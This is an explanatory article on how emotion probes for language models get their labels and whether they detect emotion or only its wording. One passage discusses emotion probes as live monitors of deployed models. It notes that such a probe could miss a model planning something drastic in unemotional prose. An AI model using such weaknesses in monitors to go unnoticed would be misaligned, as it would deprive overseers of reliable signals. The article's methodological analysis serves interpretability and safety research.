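# Where emotion probes for language models get their labels, and whether they detect more than the wording of the text

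## What is an emotion probe, and what could its labels describe?

An emotion probe is a small classifier that predicts an emotion, such as anger or joy, from the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on examples already labeled with emotions, without changing the language model, and then apply it to new text. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Grammatical labels seldom cause trouble, since a linguist can check whether a word is a noun. It is much less clear what an emotion label describes, and any confusion in the labels carries over to the probe.

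### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. It may contain a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

Each layer adds its result to the vector that is already there:

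> hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The attention step copies information from one token's hidden state to another's, while the feed-forward step works on each token separately. If a user writes "I am furious about this bill", the hidden state for "bill" at first reflects that word alone. A few layers later, attention may have added the information that somebody is furious.

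Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, measured this build-up by training separate probes at five depths to sort Reddit-style comments into six emotions and neutral, reading only the last token. In the model Qwen3-4B, the probe before the first layer got 14% right, the chance rate for seven categories. Accuracy rose to 64% a quarter of the way up and 80% three quarters of the way up. A probe's score is therefore specific to the layer and token position it reads, and researchers differ in which they use. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, average the hidden states of all the tokens in a text.

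### Two kinds of probe

Most emotion probes use one of two simple methods. Logistic regression turns a hidden state into a probability:

> p(anger | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and σ converts w · h + b to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. When there are several emotions, each has its own weights, and the probe outputs the emotion with the highest score.

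The other method needs only averages. The researcher takes the mean hidden state of the angry examples and subtracts the mean of the rest:

> v = μ(anger) − μ(rest), score = (v · h) / ‖v‖

The difference v, which researchers call an emotion vector, is a direction in the space of hidden states. The score measures how far a new hidden state lies along it. For each of eight emotions, Khan and colleagues subtract the average of the other seven means from that emotion's mean. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed 171 emotion vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that the model wrote on request.

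Logistic regression and the difference of means can return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*, which studies probes for true and false statements. If the hidden states also vary along a second feature whose direction overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression tilts w to reduce interference from that feature, because the tilt separates the two classes more cleanly. The difference of means still points from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. In the larger models they tested, both methods classified about equally well, but adding the difference of means to the hidden states usually did more to change which statements the model treated as true. Two probes with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how much their directions affect the model's behaviour.

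Some researchers prefer a more flexible probe, such as Zhang and Zhong's small two-layer network. Flexible probes can memorise their training labels, so researchers check for this by measuring selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random ones.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to activated. Fury is unpleasant and activated, gloom is unpleasant and calm, and serenity is pleasant and calm. A probe can target one of these scales instead of an emotion category. For instance, Khan and colleagues build a valence direction by subtracting the average of four negative emotion vectors from the average of four positive ones.

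The valence and arousal scales also appear when researchers don't build them into the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main axes along which their 171 vectors differ. The first axis correlated with human ratings of valence at r = 0.81 and the second with ratings of arousal at r = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated the valence axis in two small open models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83.

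This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe could reproduce the psychologists' two scales while picking up little beyond the meanings of emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple embedding model, applied to the same stories or even to the emotion words alone, might produce a similar map.

### Scores

A probe can memorise the examples it is fitted on, so researchers fit it on one part of the data and test it on a held-out part. Zhang and Zhong held out 10% of their corpus. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly.

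Another common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If three angry texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the angry text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how rare the target is, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when it scans millions of ordinary messages for a few desperate ones.

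Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share its quirks, so a probe can score well on them by learning those quirks. Sofroniew and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to dialogues in which a character openly expressed one of 15 emotions, hid it, or talked about something else. On the held-out tenth, accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across five types of dialogue, with chance below 7%. But when they ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have fitted peculiarities of the training data. A probe that relies on such peculiarities is less likely to pass a test on a second, independent dataset, such as the one Khan and colleagues include.

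### One sentence, five readings

Suppose now that a probe outputs "anger" for "I am furious about this bill". It may have picked up any of these:

- the word "furious";
- surface sentiment, the negative tone that is available from the words without working out what they mean together;
- the anger of the person who wrote the sentence;
- the emotion suited to the reply, if the model is about to be indignant on the user's behalf;
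- a state of the model itself, meaning an internal condition that shapes its behaviour somewhat as anger shapes a person's.

If all five readings always coincide in a training set, every text labelled "anger" contains an anger word, sounds negative, comes from an angry writer, calls for an indignant reply and puts the model into whatever state it has for anger. No other text does any of this. The five possible labels are then the same column of ones and zeros. The fitting procedure receives the hidden states and that column, so it returns the same w, b and v whichever reading the researcher had in mind. A held-out test from the same set gives all five readings the same score, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

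Only texts for which the possible meanings of a label differ can help us tell what a probe detects. The writer of "My neighbour is furious about this bill and I find it hilarious" uses the word "furious" but is amused. "They charged me twice and then hung up on me" probably conveys anger, though it doesn't name the emotion. The emotion of a message can also differ from that of the reply, since a furious customer should normally get a calm answer.

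*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) illustrates the first of these distinctions with the sentence "I am absolutely furious about this". A probe that separates it from a neutral sentence may have detected anger or just the word "furious". Keeman points out that both explanations predict the same result on text full of emotion words. The distinction between writer and reply also matters. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good answer would have, then took probe readings at the end of the user's message and just before the reply. The two sets of readings correlated at only r = 0.11.

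Work on truth probes shows that a probe can appear to detect one property when it was trained to detect another, if it is tested only on data where the two are correlated. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text, without using truth labels. The probes accurately separated true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary, where likelihood and truth were strongly correlated (r = 0.95). They did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative.

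The words alone could supply much of an emotion probe's score. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe sorted held-out texts into ten emotion categories with 63.6% accuracy, where chance was 10%. A text baseline, meaning a classifier that gets only shallow features of the input (here, weighted word counts), reached 54.6%. Word counts therefore match about five sixths of the probe's margin over chance. The remaining nine points are a real gain, but they could come from word order or negation, which word counts ignore, as easily as from a representation of emotion.

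### Where the labels come from

The label source is whatever supplies the right answers in training, and it limits which of the five readings a researcher can defend. One source is the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions. Another is GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled by human annotators, which Khan and colleagues used for their vectors. Zhang and Zhong had another language model, Qwen3-32B, label their data.

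In role-play, the researcher instructs the model to express an emotion and uses the instruction as the label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, did this with six emotions, and a linear probe separated all six without error at the first layer. The prompt contains the instruction, and a single attention step can copy information forward from it, so success at this layer probably reflects the wording of the prompt more than any emotional processing. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, also built their probes from role-play, using pairs of opposite instructions such as sad and happy. They then compared the probes with self-reports, in which the model rates its own state from 0 to 9.

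| Label source | What the label literally records | Who supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | The emotion that people associate with a single word | People who rate words out of context | NRC Emotion Lexicon |
| Annotated text | The emotion that a reader attributes to a text | Human annotators or another language model | Khan and colleagues; Zhang and Zhong |
| Stories written to order | The emotion that the prompt requests for a character | The researcher, who sets the emotion; a model writes the story | Sofroniew and colleagues |
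| Role-play | The emotion that the instruction tells the model to express | The researcher | Wang and colleagues; Martorell and Bianchi |
| Self-report | The rating that the model outputs when someone asks about its state | The model under study | Ratings from 0 to 9 in Martorell and Bianchi |

Self-report is the only label source that is nominally about the model's own state, and a self-report is itself model output. Martorell and Bianchi compare their probes with self-reported ratings but don't use those ratings as training labels.

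### Monitoring, welfare and felt experience

These distinctions matter in practice because developers want to use emotion probes on deployed models. Sofroniew and colleagues propose running them as live monitors, so that a strong reading for desperation or anger could trigger closer checks or a human review. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* suggests that they could give early warning of misaligned internal states. If such a probe mostly detects emotion words, it will flag a novelist's draft and may miss a model that plans something drastic in unemotional prose.

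Welfare assessment raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists emotion probes beside self-reports among its methods for assessing the model's welfare. An independent check is appealing because self-reports are suspect. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the concern raised most often in the model's answers is that its self-reports may be invalid, because training may have taught it to answer positively. But probe readings can be just as hard to interpret. A LessWrong commentary, *fable and mythos model welfare*, recounts that probes on the related model Mythos 5 showed more joy and less fear when the question opened with a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team. The greeting may have improved some state of the model, or it may only have made a cheerful reply more fitting.

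A good score shows that a probe can recover the label from the hidden states. As Belinkov stresses, it does not show that the model uses that information. Nor does it show that the model feels anything. No label source in the table records felt experience, so even perfect accuracy on those labels could not amount to detecting it. Sofroniew and colleagues find that the same emotion vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the AI assistant, and they state that their results do not show subjective experience. Khan and colleagues similarly use the term "emotion vector" only for directions associated with labelled emotional content.

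## What do emotion lexicons and human annotations teach a probe?

An emotion lexicon lists the emotional associations of words. Researchers can use one to label text automatically or to check a probe trained on other labels. In an annotated corpus, people read whole comments or stories before choosing a label. Neither source contains information about the model, so a probe can learn from them at most how the model represents the emotion that people find in a text.

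### The NRC lexicons

Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada (NRC) has built several widely available lexicons. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, or EmoLex, has yes-or-no entries. According to Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*, crowdworkers recorded whether each word goes with anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or trust, and whether it is positive or negative.

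A word can be associated with an emotion without denoting it. As Mohammad (2020) explains in *Sentiment Analysis*, "rage" denotes anger, while "negligence" and "betrayal" are only associated with it. If a researcher labels texts with EmoLex, a dry court report about negligence may end up in the anger class. A probe trained on that class will learn something about legal topics along with anger.

The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (VAD) Lexicon has graded scores. Its third scale, dominance, runs from weak and controlled by others to powerful and in control. In *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, Mohammad (2018) used best-worst scaling to obtain the scores. For valence, an annotator sees four words, A, B, C and D, and picks the most positive and the most negative. If the annotator picks A as most positive and D as most negative, these choices determine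 the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

Each of the 20,007 words appeared in eight different sets of four, and at least six people judged each set. That makes about 48 judgements per word, which a simple formula turns into a score:

> score = share of judgements that picked the word as highest − share that picked it as lowest

If annotators picked a word as highest 30 times out of 48 and as lowest 6 times, it would score 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5. Mohammad then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale "happy" has a valence of 1.000 and "nightmare" has a valence of 0.005.

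To measure reliability, Mohammad repeatedly split the judgements into random halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. The table compares the results with those for an older lexicon, published in 2013, which Warriner and colleagues built using ordinary rating scales. The table covers the 13,915 words in both lexicons.

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
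| Split-half reliability, NRC VAD | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Split-half reliability, Warriner and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Correlation between the two lexicons | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Annotators of the two lexicons largely agree about which words are pleasant, but their dominance scores correlate only weakly. Mohammad suspects that the older study's annotators did not fully separate dominance from valence, since the two scores correlate at 0.72 in that study. The result of comparing a probe with human ratings therefore depends on which ratings the researcher picks. Sofroniew and colleagues reported an arousal correlation of 0.66 for their emotion vectors, which is slightly higher than the arousal correlation between the two lexicons, though they compared far fewer words.

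In *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, Mohammad (2025) expanded the lexicon to 55,001 terms, using a new method in which annotators rated each new term from −3 to 3. He added these terms and their average ratings to the 2018 entries. Reliability rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. Mohammad asked annotators to choose the options "that most English speakers will agree with", which probably helped raise reliability. The scores therefore record what annotators believe the common association to be, so an annotator who hates parties should still rate "party" as positive.

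### Labelling a text by its words

The simplest way to label a text with a lexicon is to average the scores of its words. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) does this for posts on Twitter and Weibo:

> valence of a post = sum over its words of (count × valence) / total number of words

*Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives valence scores of −0.896 for "sadness" and 0.75 for "contentment", on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose for simplicity that every other word scores 0 and that a sentence's score is the average over its words. "The sadness has finally lifted" then scores −0.896 / 5, or about −0.18, and "There was no contentment in that house" scores 0.75 / 7, or about 0.11. This method therefore labels the sentence about relief negative and the bleak one positive.

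Larger lexicons can correct some of these errors. Mohammad has published a list of about 3,200 terms that shows how negators, modals and adverbs change the sentiment of a phrase. *Breaking Bad* (Mohammad, 2025) adds ratings for about 10,000 multiword expressions, along with ratings for the words in them. But a list of phrases won't help with "The funeral was called off because he is alive". "Funeral" lowers the average even though the sentence is good news, and recognizing that requires knowing what funerals are for. Lexicons can also miss negative emotion, as in Mohammad's example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without any overtly negative word.

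These errors matter on longer texts as well. Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, scored 15,678 model-written descriptions of people, countries and other subjects, once with NRC word averages and once with a language model as judge. The two sets of valence scores correlated at about r = 0.60, while scores from two judge models correlated at 0.95. Part of the gap arises because the judges rated the attitude towards the named subject, and a word average can't separate that subject from everything else in the paragraph.

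When a text's label is the average of its words' lexicon scores, the label is a weighted word count, which a probe can easily learn to predict. Suppose that for some direction w, w · e is close to the valence of each word, where e is the word's vector before the first layer. Averaging these vectors over a text and taking the dot product with w then approximately reproduces the lexicon label, without any of the model's later processing. We should therefore expect high accuracy on such labels even if the model represented nothing beyond the meanings of single words.

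### Comparing a probe's map with a lexicon

Mohammad also recommends the lexicon as a source of reference scores for evaluating automatic methods. In probing research, this means training the probe on other labels and then checking whether its results agree with the lexicon's scores.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) uses GoEmotions, a corpus of labelled Reddit comments, to map how language models represent emotions. Choi and Weber fitted a logistic regression for every pair of emotions and treated its held-out accuracy as the distance between the two. The more accurately the classifier separates joy from anger, for example, the farther apart they lie. From these distances they drew a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer, then rotated and rescaled each map to match the valence and arousal scores in ANEW, a 1999 lexicon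 of about 1,000 words that covers 17 of the 28 GoEmotions categories.

Choi and Weber repeated the fit 2,000 times with shuffled emotion names to find out how good a match could arise by chance. The real maps matched significantly better at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

The researchers did not use ANEW to label the comments or in any other part of the training, so the training did not guarantee this agreement. The shuffling test excludes only an arbitrary arrangement of the emotions, and a map based entirely on the emotion words in the comments would probably pass it too. In Gemma, the average pairwise accuracy exceeded 0.9 at every layer, including the earliest ones, where the model has done little to combine words. In Mistral, accuracy was only about 0.55 at the weakest layers and the early maps did not match ANEW, which suggests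 that the separation in Mistral depends more on context.

### Readers and writers

According to Choi and Weber, GoEmotions contains 58,009 comments with labels for 27 emotions and neutral. Three or five raters from a pool of 82 judged each comment. The raters had not written the comments, so a label of "anger" means readers attributed anger to the text.

In another corpus, crowd-enVENT, the label describes the writer's own emotion. The researchers named an emotion and asked people to recount an event from their lives that had caused it.

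Readers' labels and writers' labels have different errors. A reader can misjudge the writer, but has to base the label on something in the text, so a good probe can in principle find the same evidence. A writer knows the emotion but may not express it in the text. "My sister moved to Canada" could come from someone who was sad, proud or relieved. If the label is "relief", a probe can only guess it from that sentence. A probe may therefore score low on writers' labels only because the texts are uninformative. When a probe scores high on readers' labels, that is partly because the emotion was clear enough in the text for readers to name.

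### What disagreement does to a probe

Mohammad reports that annotators agree significantly less when labeling emotion and valence than when doing tasks such as identifying parts of speech. Some sentences can reasonably be labeled in more than one way. Given "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis", one annotator may record the speaker's presumed sadness, while another may record no emotion because the speaker could be reading the news.

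Chetvergov and colleagues had four people annotate texts about each of 325 subjects, using 28 emotion labels that they converted to valence, arousal and dominance scores. Individual annotators correlated at r = 0.80 for valence, 0.70 for dominance and only 0.50 for arousal. These figures look much worse than the split-half reliabilities of the NRC lexicon, but they measure something else. The NRC figures compare averages over many judgements, and averaging cancels much of the disagreement. If k annotators correlate with one another at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of their average:

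> reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Averaging ratings from four annotators gives a reliability of 0.80 for arousal if the correlation between annotators is 0.50, and 0.94 for valence if the correlation is 0.80. A probe trained on these averages has much more reliable labels than one trained on a single person's ratings.

The effect of the remaining errors depends on whether they are random. Suppose that a share a of the texts labelled "anger" are not angry, and a share b of all the other texts are. If the mislabelled texts are otherwise typical of their true class, the difference of means becomes

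> v(noisy) = (1 − a − b) × v(clean)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the emotion vector keeps its direction and 75% of its length. Label errors lower the measured accuracy more than they harm the probe, because a correct prediction is counted as an error whenever the label is wrong.

Real annotators don't make random errors, however. They probably misread sarcasm and in-jokes more often than plain complaints. If jokes make up the share a of the "anger" class, and b is zero, the vector is

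> v = (1 − a) × (μ(anger) − μ(rest)) + a × (μ(jokes) − μ(rest))

Now the vector points partly towards jokes, and a held-out test won't reveal it, because the held-out labels contain the same mistake.

### Keeping only the clearest comments

One remedy is to discard comments on which the raters disagree. Choi and Weber keep only comments with a single label and agreement between raters, about 83% of the corpus. But raters probably agree most readily on comments that name the emotion outright, so the remaining labels may be easier to predict from the wording.

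Choi and Weber then apply a much stricter filter: they ask the model under study to pick the right emotion from a shuffled list, and train their probes only on the comments it gets right. About 14% of comments pass for Mistral, 19% for Gemma and 21% for Llama. In the training set, the readers' label and the model's answer therefore always match. A probe that predicts which emotion word the model is about to output would do as well on this set as one that detects the emotion in the comment.

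The comments that the model misclassified help distinguish these possibilities, because their human labels differ from the model's answers. Choi and Weber found that the hidden states for these comments tend to lie between the two emotions, near the boundary where the pairwise classifier is undecided. They lie slightly closer to the human label in the early layers and slightly closer to the model's wrong answer in the late layers. So the same probe seems to respond to the comment in the early layers and to the model's forthcoming answer in the late ones.

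### The case for human labels

Public human labels are still the natural place to start when studying how a model represents emotion in text. Anyone can download GoEmotions or the NRC lexicons for research, so two laboratories can test their probes against the same labels. Choi and Weber could run one set of comments through three models and attribute the differences to the models. The NRC scores also have published reliabilities, so researchers know roughly how much agreement to expect.

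These labels describe the text instead of the model, which is what some uses require. A developer who wants to know whether a model detects that a customer sounds angry, for example, needs labels from people who read customers' messages.

### A language model as annotator

Human annotation is slow, so some researchers have a language model label the text instead. Zhang and Zhong started by having Qwen3-32B label 300,000 Reddit comments. Too many were neutral, so they also had the model rewrite neutral comments to express an assigned emotion and write about 60,000 new posts. The model then labeled these too, bringing the corpus to more than 400,000 texts, several times as many as GoEmotions.

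The procedure introduces a cue that human annotation would not. By Zhang and Zhong's counts, about 52% of the emotional examples are rewritten or newly composed, compared with 18% of the neutral ones. For fear, the share is 77%. A probe could therefore separate emotional from neutral text partly by recognising Qwen's prose. It could also use length, since the rewritten comments tend to be longer than the originals.

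Some labels are plainly wrong. One of Zhang and Zhong's example messages, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!", is labeled sadness.

Probes on the last layer of the smallest Qwen model matched Qwen3-32B's labels for 72% of the test texts, and those on the largest matched 81%. These figures measure agreement with another model of the same family, which Zhang and Zhong acknowledge may be circular. But probes on three Llama models reached 74% to 77%, so most of what the labels capture is not specific to Qwen.

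Zhang and Zhong's baseline does not test how well a probe can detect emotion from wording alone, though their corpus could have been used to do so. They probe the last token's vector before the first layer and treat the chance-level score as the amount of emotional signal without context. But at that point the vector contains nothing about the earlier words, so the probe would fail even on a text that consists of the word "furious" and a full stop. The average of all the word vectors would have made a fairer baseline.

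### Transfer between datasets

A probe that has learned one corpus's peculiarities should fail on another corpus. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) looked for emotion directions that hold across many datasets. They started with synthetic data, which contained neutral sentences and versions of them in several emotions, and found the main directions along which the hidden states varied. They then compared the emotional space these directions define with hidden states from eight human-labelled datasets, including Reddit comments, tweets, headlines, German plays and Hindi stories.

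The average hidden state for an emotion in the human data pointed in nearly the same direction as the average for that emotion in the synthetic data. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged between 0.83 and 0.94 across models and language groups. These values are informative only if mismatched emotions, such as anger in one dataset and joy in the other, have clearly lower similarity.

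The probe results are more mixed. Average accuracy ranged from 39% to 47%, and accuracy varied widely between datasets. On EmoEvent, a set of English and Spanish tweets, four of the five models scored 11%, which is chance if the probes choose among the nine emotions that appear elsewhere in the paper. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the probes were trained on the synthetic sentences or on the human datasets. The results test transfer only if the probes were trained on the synthetic sentences.

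The EmoEvent result also casts doubt on the geometric evidence, since similar geometry evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe can predict the labels. Reichman and colleagues measured how much distances between texts stretch or shrink from the synthetic to the human data, with 1 as the ideal. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the English EmoEvent tweets, the average was 1.04, yet the probe's accuracy was 11%. On CARER, another set of tweets, the probe reached 58% even though 40% of the same model's layers showed severe distortion.

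A probe that transfers successfully between Reddit comments, headlines and Hindi stories can't depend on Reddit slang, a typical length or one set of annotators. But it could still depend on a cue that all the datasets share, most obviously emotion words. Suppose anger words occur in 60% of the angry texts and 5% of the others in every dataset. A probe that detects only those words will classify 60% of the angry texts and 95% of the others correctly, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on every dataset.

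Reichman and colleagues argue that surface features do not explain their result, because the datasets differ greatly in sentence length, reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary, but none of these measures counts emotion words. They also show that a set of mathematics problems fits the emotional space very badly, with an average stretch of about 29. Those problems, however, lack emotion words as well as emotional situations. Transfer across languages does not rule out reliance on emotion words either, since a multilingual model may represent "sad" and its French or Hindi equivalent in similar ways.

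Reichman and colleagues' analysis of individual neurons is open to the same objection. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 75% of the neurons in a layer could each separate one of six basic emotions from the rest with an AUROC above 0.9. They conclude that emotional information is spread throughout the network. But they represent each neuron by its highest activation on any token, so a neuron can reach that score just by responding strongly to individual emotion words. The share was already 76% in the first layer.

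Choi and Weber cite work by Tak and colleagues (2025) that suggests emotion processing is more localised, with particular parts of the model influencing its answers. Both findings could be right, because a cue that probes can read almost anywhere in the model may affect its answer at only a few places. To tell whether that cue is the emotion or the vocabulary, researchers need texts without the shared words, such as keyword-free accounts of upsetting events.

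## What do stories written to order teach a probe?

Researchers can have a language model write stories that convey an emotion without naming it. Sofroniew and colleagues did this to compute 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other groups have since used the same method on open models. Nobody has to annotate the stories, because each one is labeled with the emotion the model was asked to convey.

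### The request

Sofroniew and colleagues combined 171 emotion words with 100 topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every combination, or 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt requires a character who feels the given emotion and forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The model has to convey the emotion through actions, body language, tone of voice, thoughts and circumstances.

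The ban keeps a probe from just learning the emotion's name, but it leaves many other verbal cues. Sofroniew and colleagues published 60 sample stories, five for each of 12 emotions. In four of them, a character wipes sweaty hands on jeans (two are nervous, one is desperate and one is guilty). Hands or fingers shake in the samples for eight of the 12 emotions. "Steady" or "even" (in the sense of smooth) appears in four of the five calm stories. The stories don't always follow the ban, either. One happy story describes a laugh as "surprised and delighted", and both adjectives are on the list of 171 emotion words.

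Sofroniew and colleagues checked the content by reading ten stories for each of 30 emotions, but they gave no pass rate. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories from the same prompt and coded a sample of the same size, also 300 stories. Of these, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used the label for that emotion. One of the two failures was meant to show perplexity but showed guilt.

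This test was fairly easy because Hollowell was the only coder, and confirming that a story fits "scared" is easier than choosing "scared" over "afraid", "frightened" and "terrified". The vectors hardly distinguish these words. In Gemma 2 27B, the open model that Hollowell studied, the vector for "afraid" has a cosine similarity of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.983 with "frightened". A probe trained on these stories therefore learns far fewer than 171 distinctions.

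### From stories to vectors

The model under study then reads each story. Sofroniew and colleagues average its hidden states from the 50th token to the end, on the assumption that the emotion is apparent by then. They use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. If h(t) is the hidden state at token t and the story has T tokens, the calculation is:

> story average = mean of h(t) for t = 50, …, T
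>
> μ(e) = mean of the story averages for emotion e
>
> u(e) = μ(e) − mean of μ over all 171 emotions

The subtraction works better because all the emotions share one list of topics. Suppose a story's average is the sum of a part common to all text, a part due to the topic, a part due to the emotion and a remainder. Every emotion covers the same 100 topics equally often, so the common part and the average topic part are the same in every μ(e), and the subtraction removes them. The vector for anger should therefore not reflect topics such as fences or scholarships.

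However, the remainder cancels only if it is unrelated to the emotion. Three of the published stories use the topic "Someone finds their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop". In the desperate one, a man whose rent check has bounced is selling his belongings when he sees the ring. In the happy one, a man who has been whistling all morning buys it. In the guilty one, the man pawned it himself in Las Vegas. The ring and the pawn shop cancel, but if desperate characters are often short of money, the vector for desperation will point partly towards debt.

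Subtracting the average over all emotions also removes whatever emotional stories have in common. The vector for anger describes how angry stories differ from other emotional stories, so a low score on it does not mean that a text is unemotional. The average depends on the word list. When Sofroniew and colleagues grouped their vectors into ten clusters, 41 of the 171 words fell into a cluster for fear and overwhelm, and only two fell into a cluster for playful amusement. A list with fewer words for fear would have a different average, which would change every vector.

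### Removing neutral variation

Sofroniew and colleagues found that features unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the scores. To reduce this, they had a model write emotionless dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, on subjects such as programming, history and practical tasks. They ran the model under study on these dialogues and applied principal component analysis to its hidden states. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first K directions, just enough to account for 50% of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector:

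> v(e) = u(e) − Σ (u(e) · p(k)) p(k), summed over k = 1, …, K

Here p(1) to p(K) are the neutral directions, each of length 1. The dot product u(e) · p(k) measures how far the emotion vector u(e) extends along p(k), and the formula subtracts that amount along each direction.

A two-dimensional example shows what the projection does. Suppose the angry stories average (6, 5) and all the emotional stories together average (4, 4), so u = (2, 1). Let there be one neutral direction, p = (0.6, 0.8). Then

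> u · p = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2
>
> v = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The cleaned vector v is at right angles to p, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Suppose a neutral text has the hidden state (3, 4), which lies entirely along p, and an angry text has the hidden state (3.8, 3.4). The raw vector u gives them scores of 4.47 and 4.92, which are hard to tell apart, while v gives them scores of 0 and 1.

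The step has a milder effect on a real model. Hollowell reconstructed it with 500 neutral dialogues and found it removed 18% of the variance in Gemma's emotion vectors. The correlation between the vectors' main axis and human ratings of valence rose from 0.68 to 0.72, and the corresponding correlation for arousal rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Sofroniew and colleagues say the projection smoothed out some fluctuations between tokens, but that their qualitative findings also hold without it.

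The projection can remove only features that vary among the neutral texts. Dialogues about code and history probably differ in format and subject, so it removes those features. But the dialogues contain no suspense or trembling hands, so a probe that relies on such cues will still rely on them after the projection.

The recipe also gives each emotion vector's scores a different zero point. It subtracts the overall mean from the emotion averages, but a new text's hidden state still contains the large component that all texts share. This component adds a different constant to each emotion's score. Hollowell encountered this problem with 12 prompts that each describe an emotional situation. The intended emotion's vector scored highest for none of them. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score over the prompts, the intended emotion ranked among the top 15 for all 12. Hollowell chose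 this correction only after the first test had failed and treats the improvement as only suggestive. Comparing raw scores for anger and fear on the same message could mislead in the same way.

### What the label records

The label records only the emotion requested for a character, not how readers interpreted the story or any state of the model that wrote it. The model is told to use both first-person and third-person narration, so the character is sometimes the narrator, but is always fictional.

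A story can also contain emotions other than the labelled one. In one of the desperate stories, a man waits outside a woman's office and sees fear flash across her face. The average covers the whole passage after the opening, so her fear contributes to the vector for desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues inspected the scores token by token and found that they were generally highest where a story expresses the vector's emotion or lets a reader infer it. They concluded that the vectors mainly seem to represent the emotion, but acknowledged that some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

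They also warned more specifically, in a passage Hollowell quotes, that probes from such stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". A model that has to make an emotion unmistakable in one paragraph will use familiar signs like the sweaty palms, whereas a frightened person writing to a chatbot may just ask a short, practical question. A probe trained on stories where fear means a racing heart could miss that person's fear.

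Some evidence suggests that the vectors capture more than the cues in the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied each vector by the matrix the model uses to turn hidden states into word predictions, to show which tokens the vector makes more likely. They published the top five tokens for 12 emotions, and seven of these lists include the forbidden emotion word itself. The top tokens for anger include "anger", "angry", "rage" and "fury", although the angry stories were supposed to avoid such words. The stories' descriptions therefore produce a direction that the model also associates with the emotion's name.

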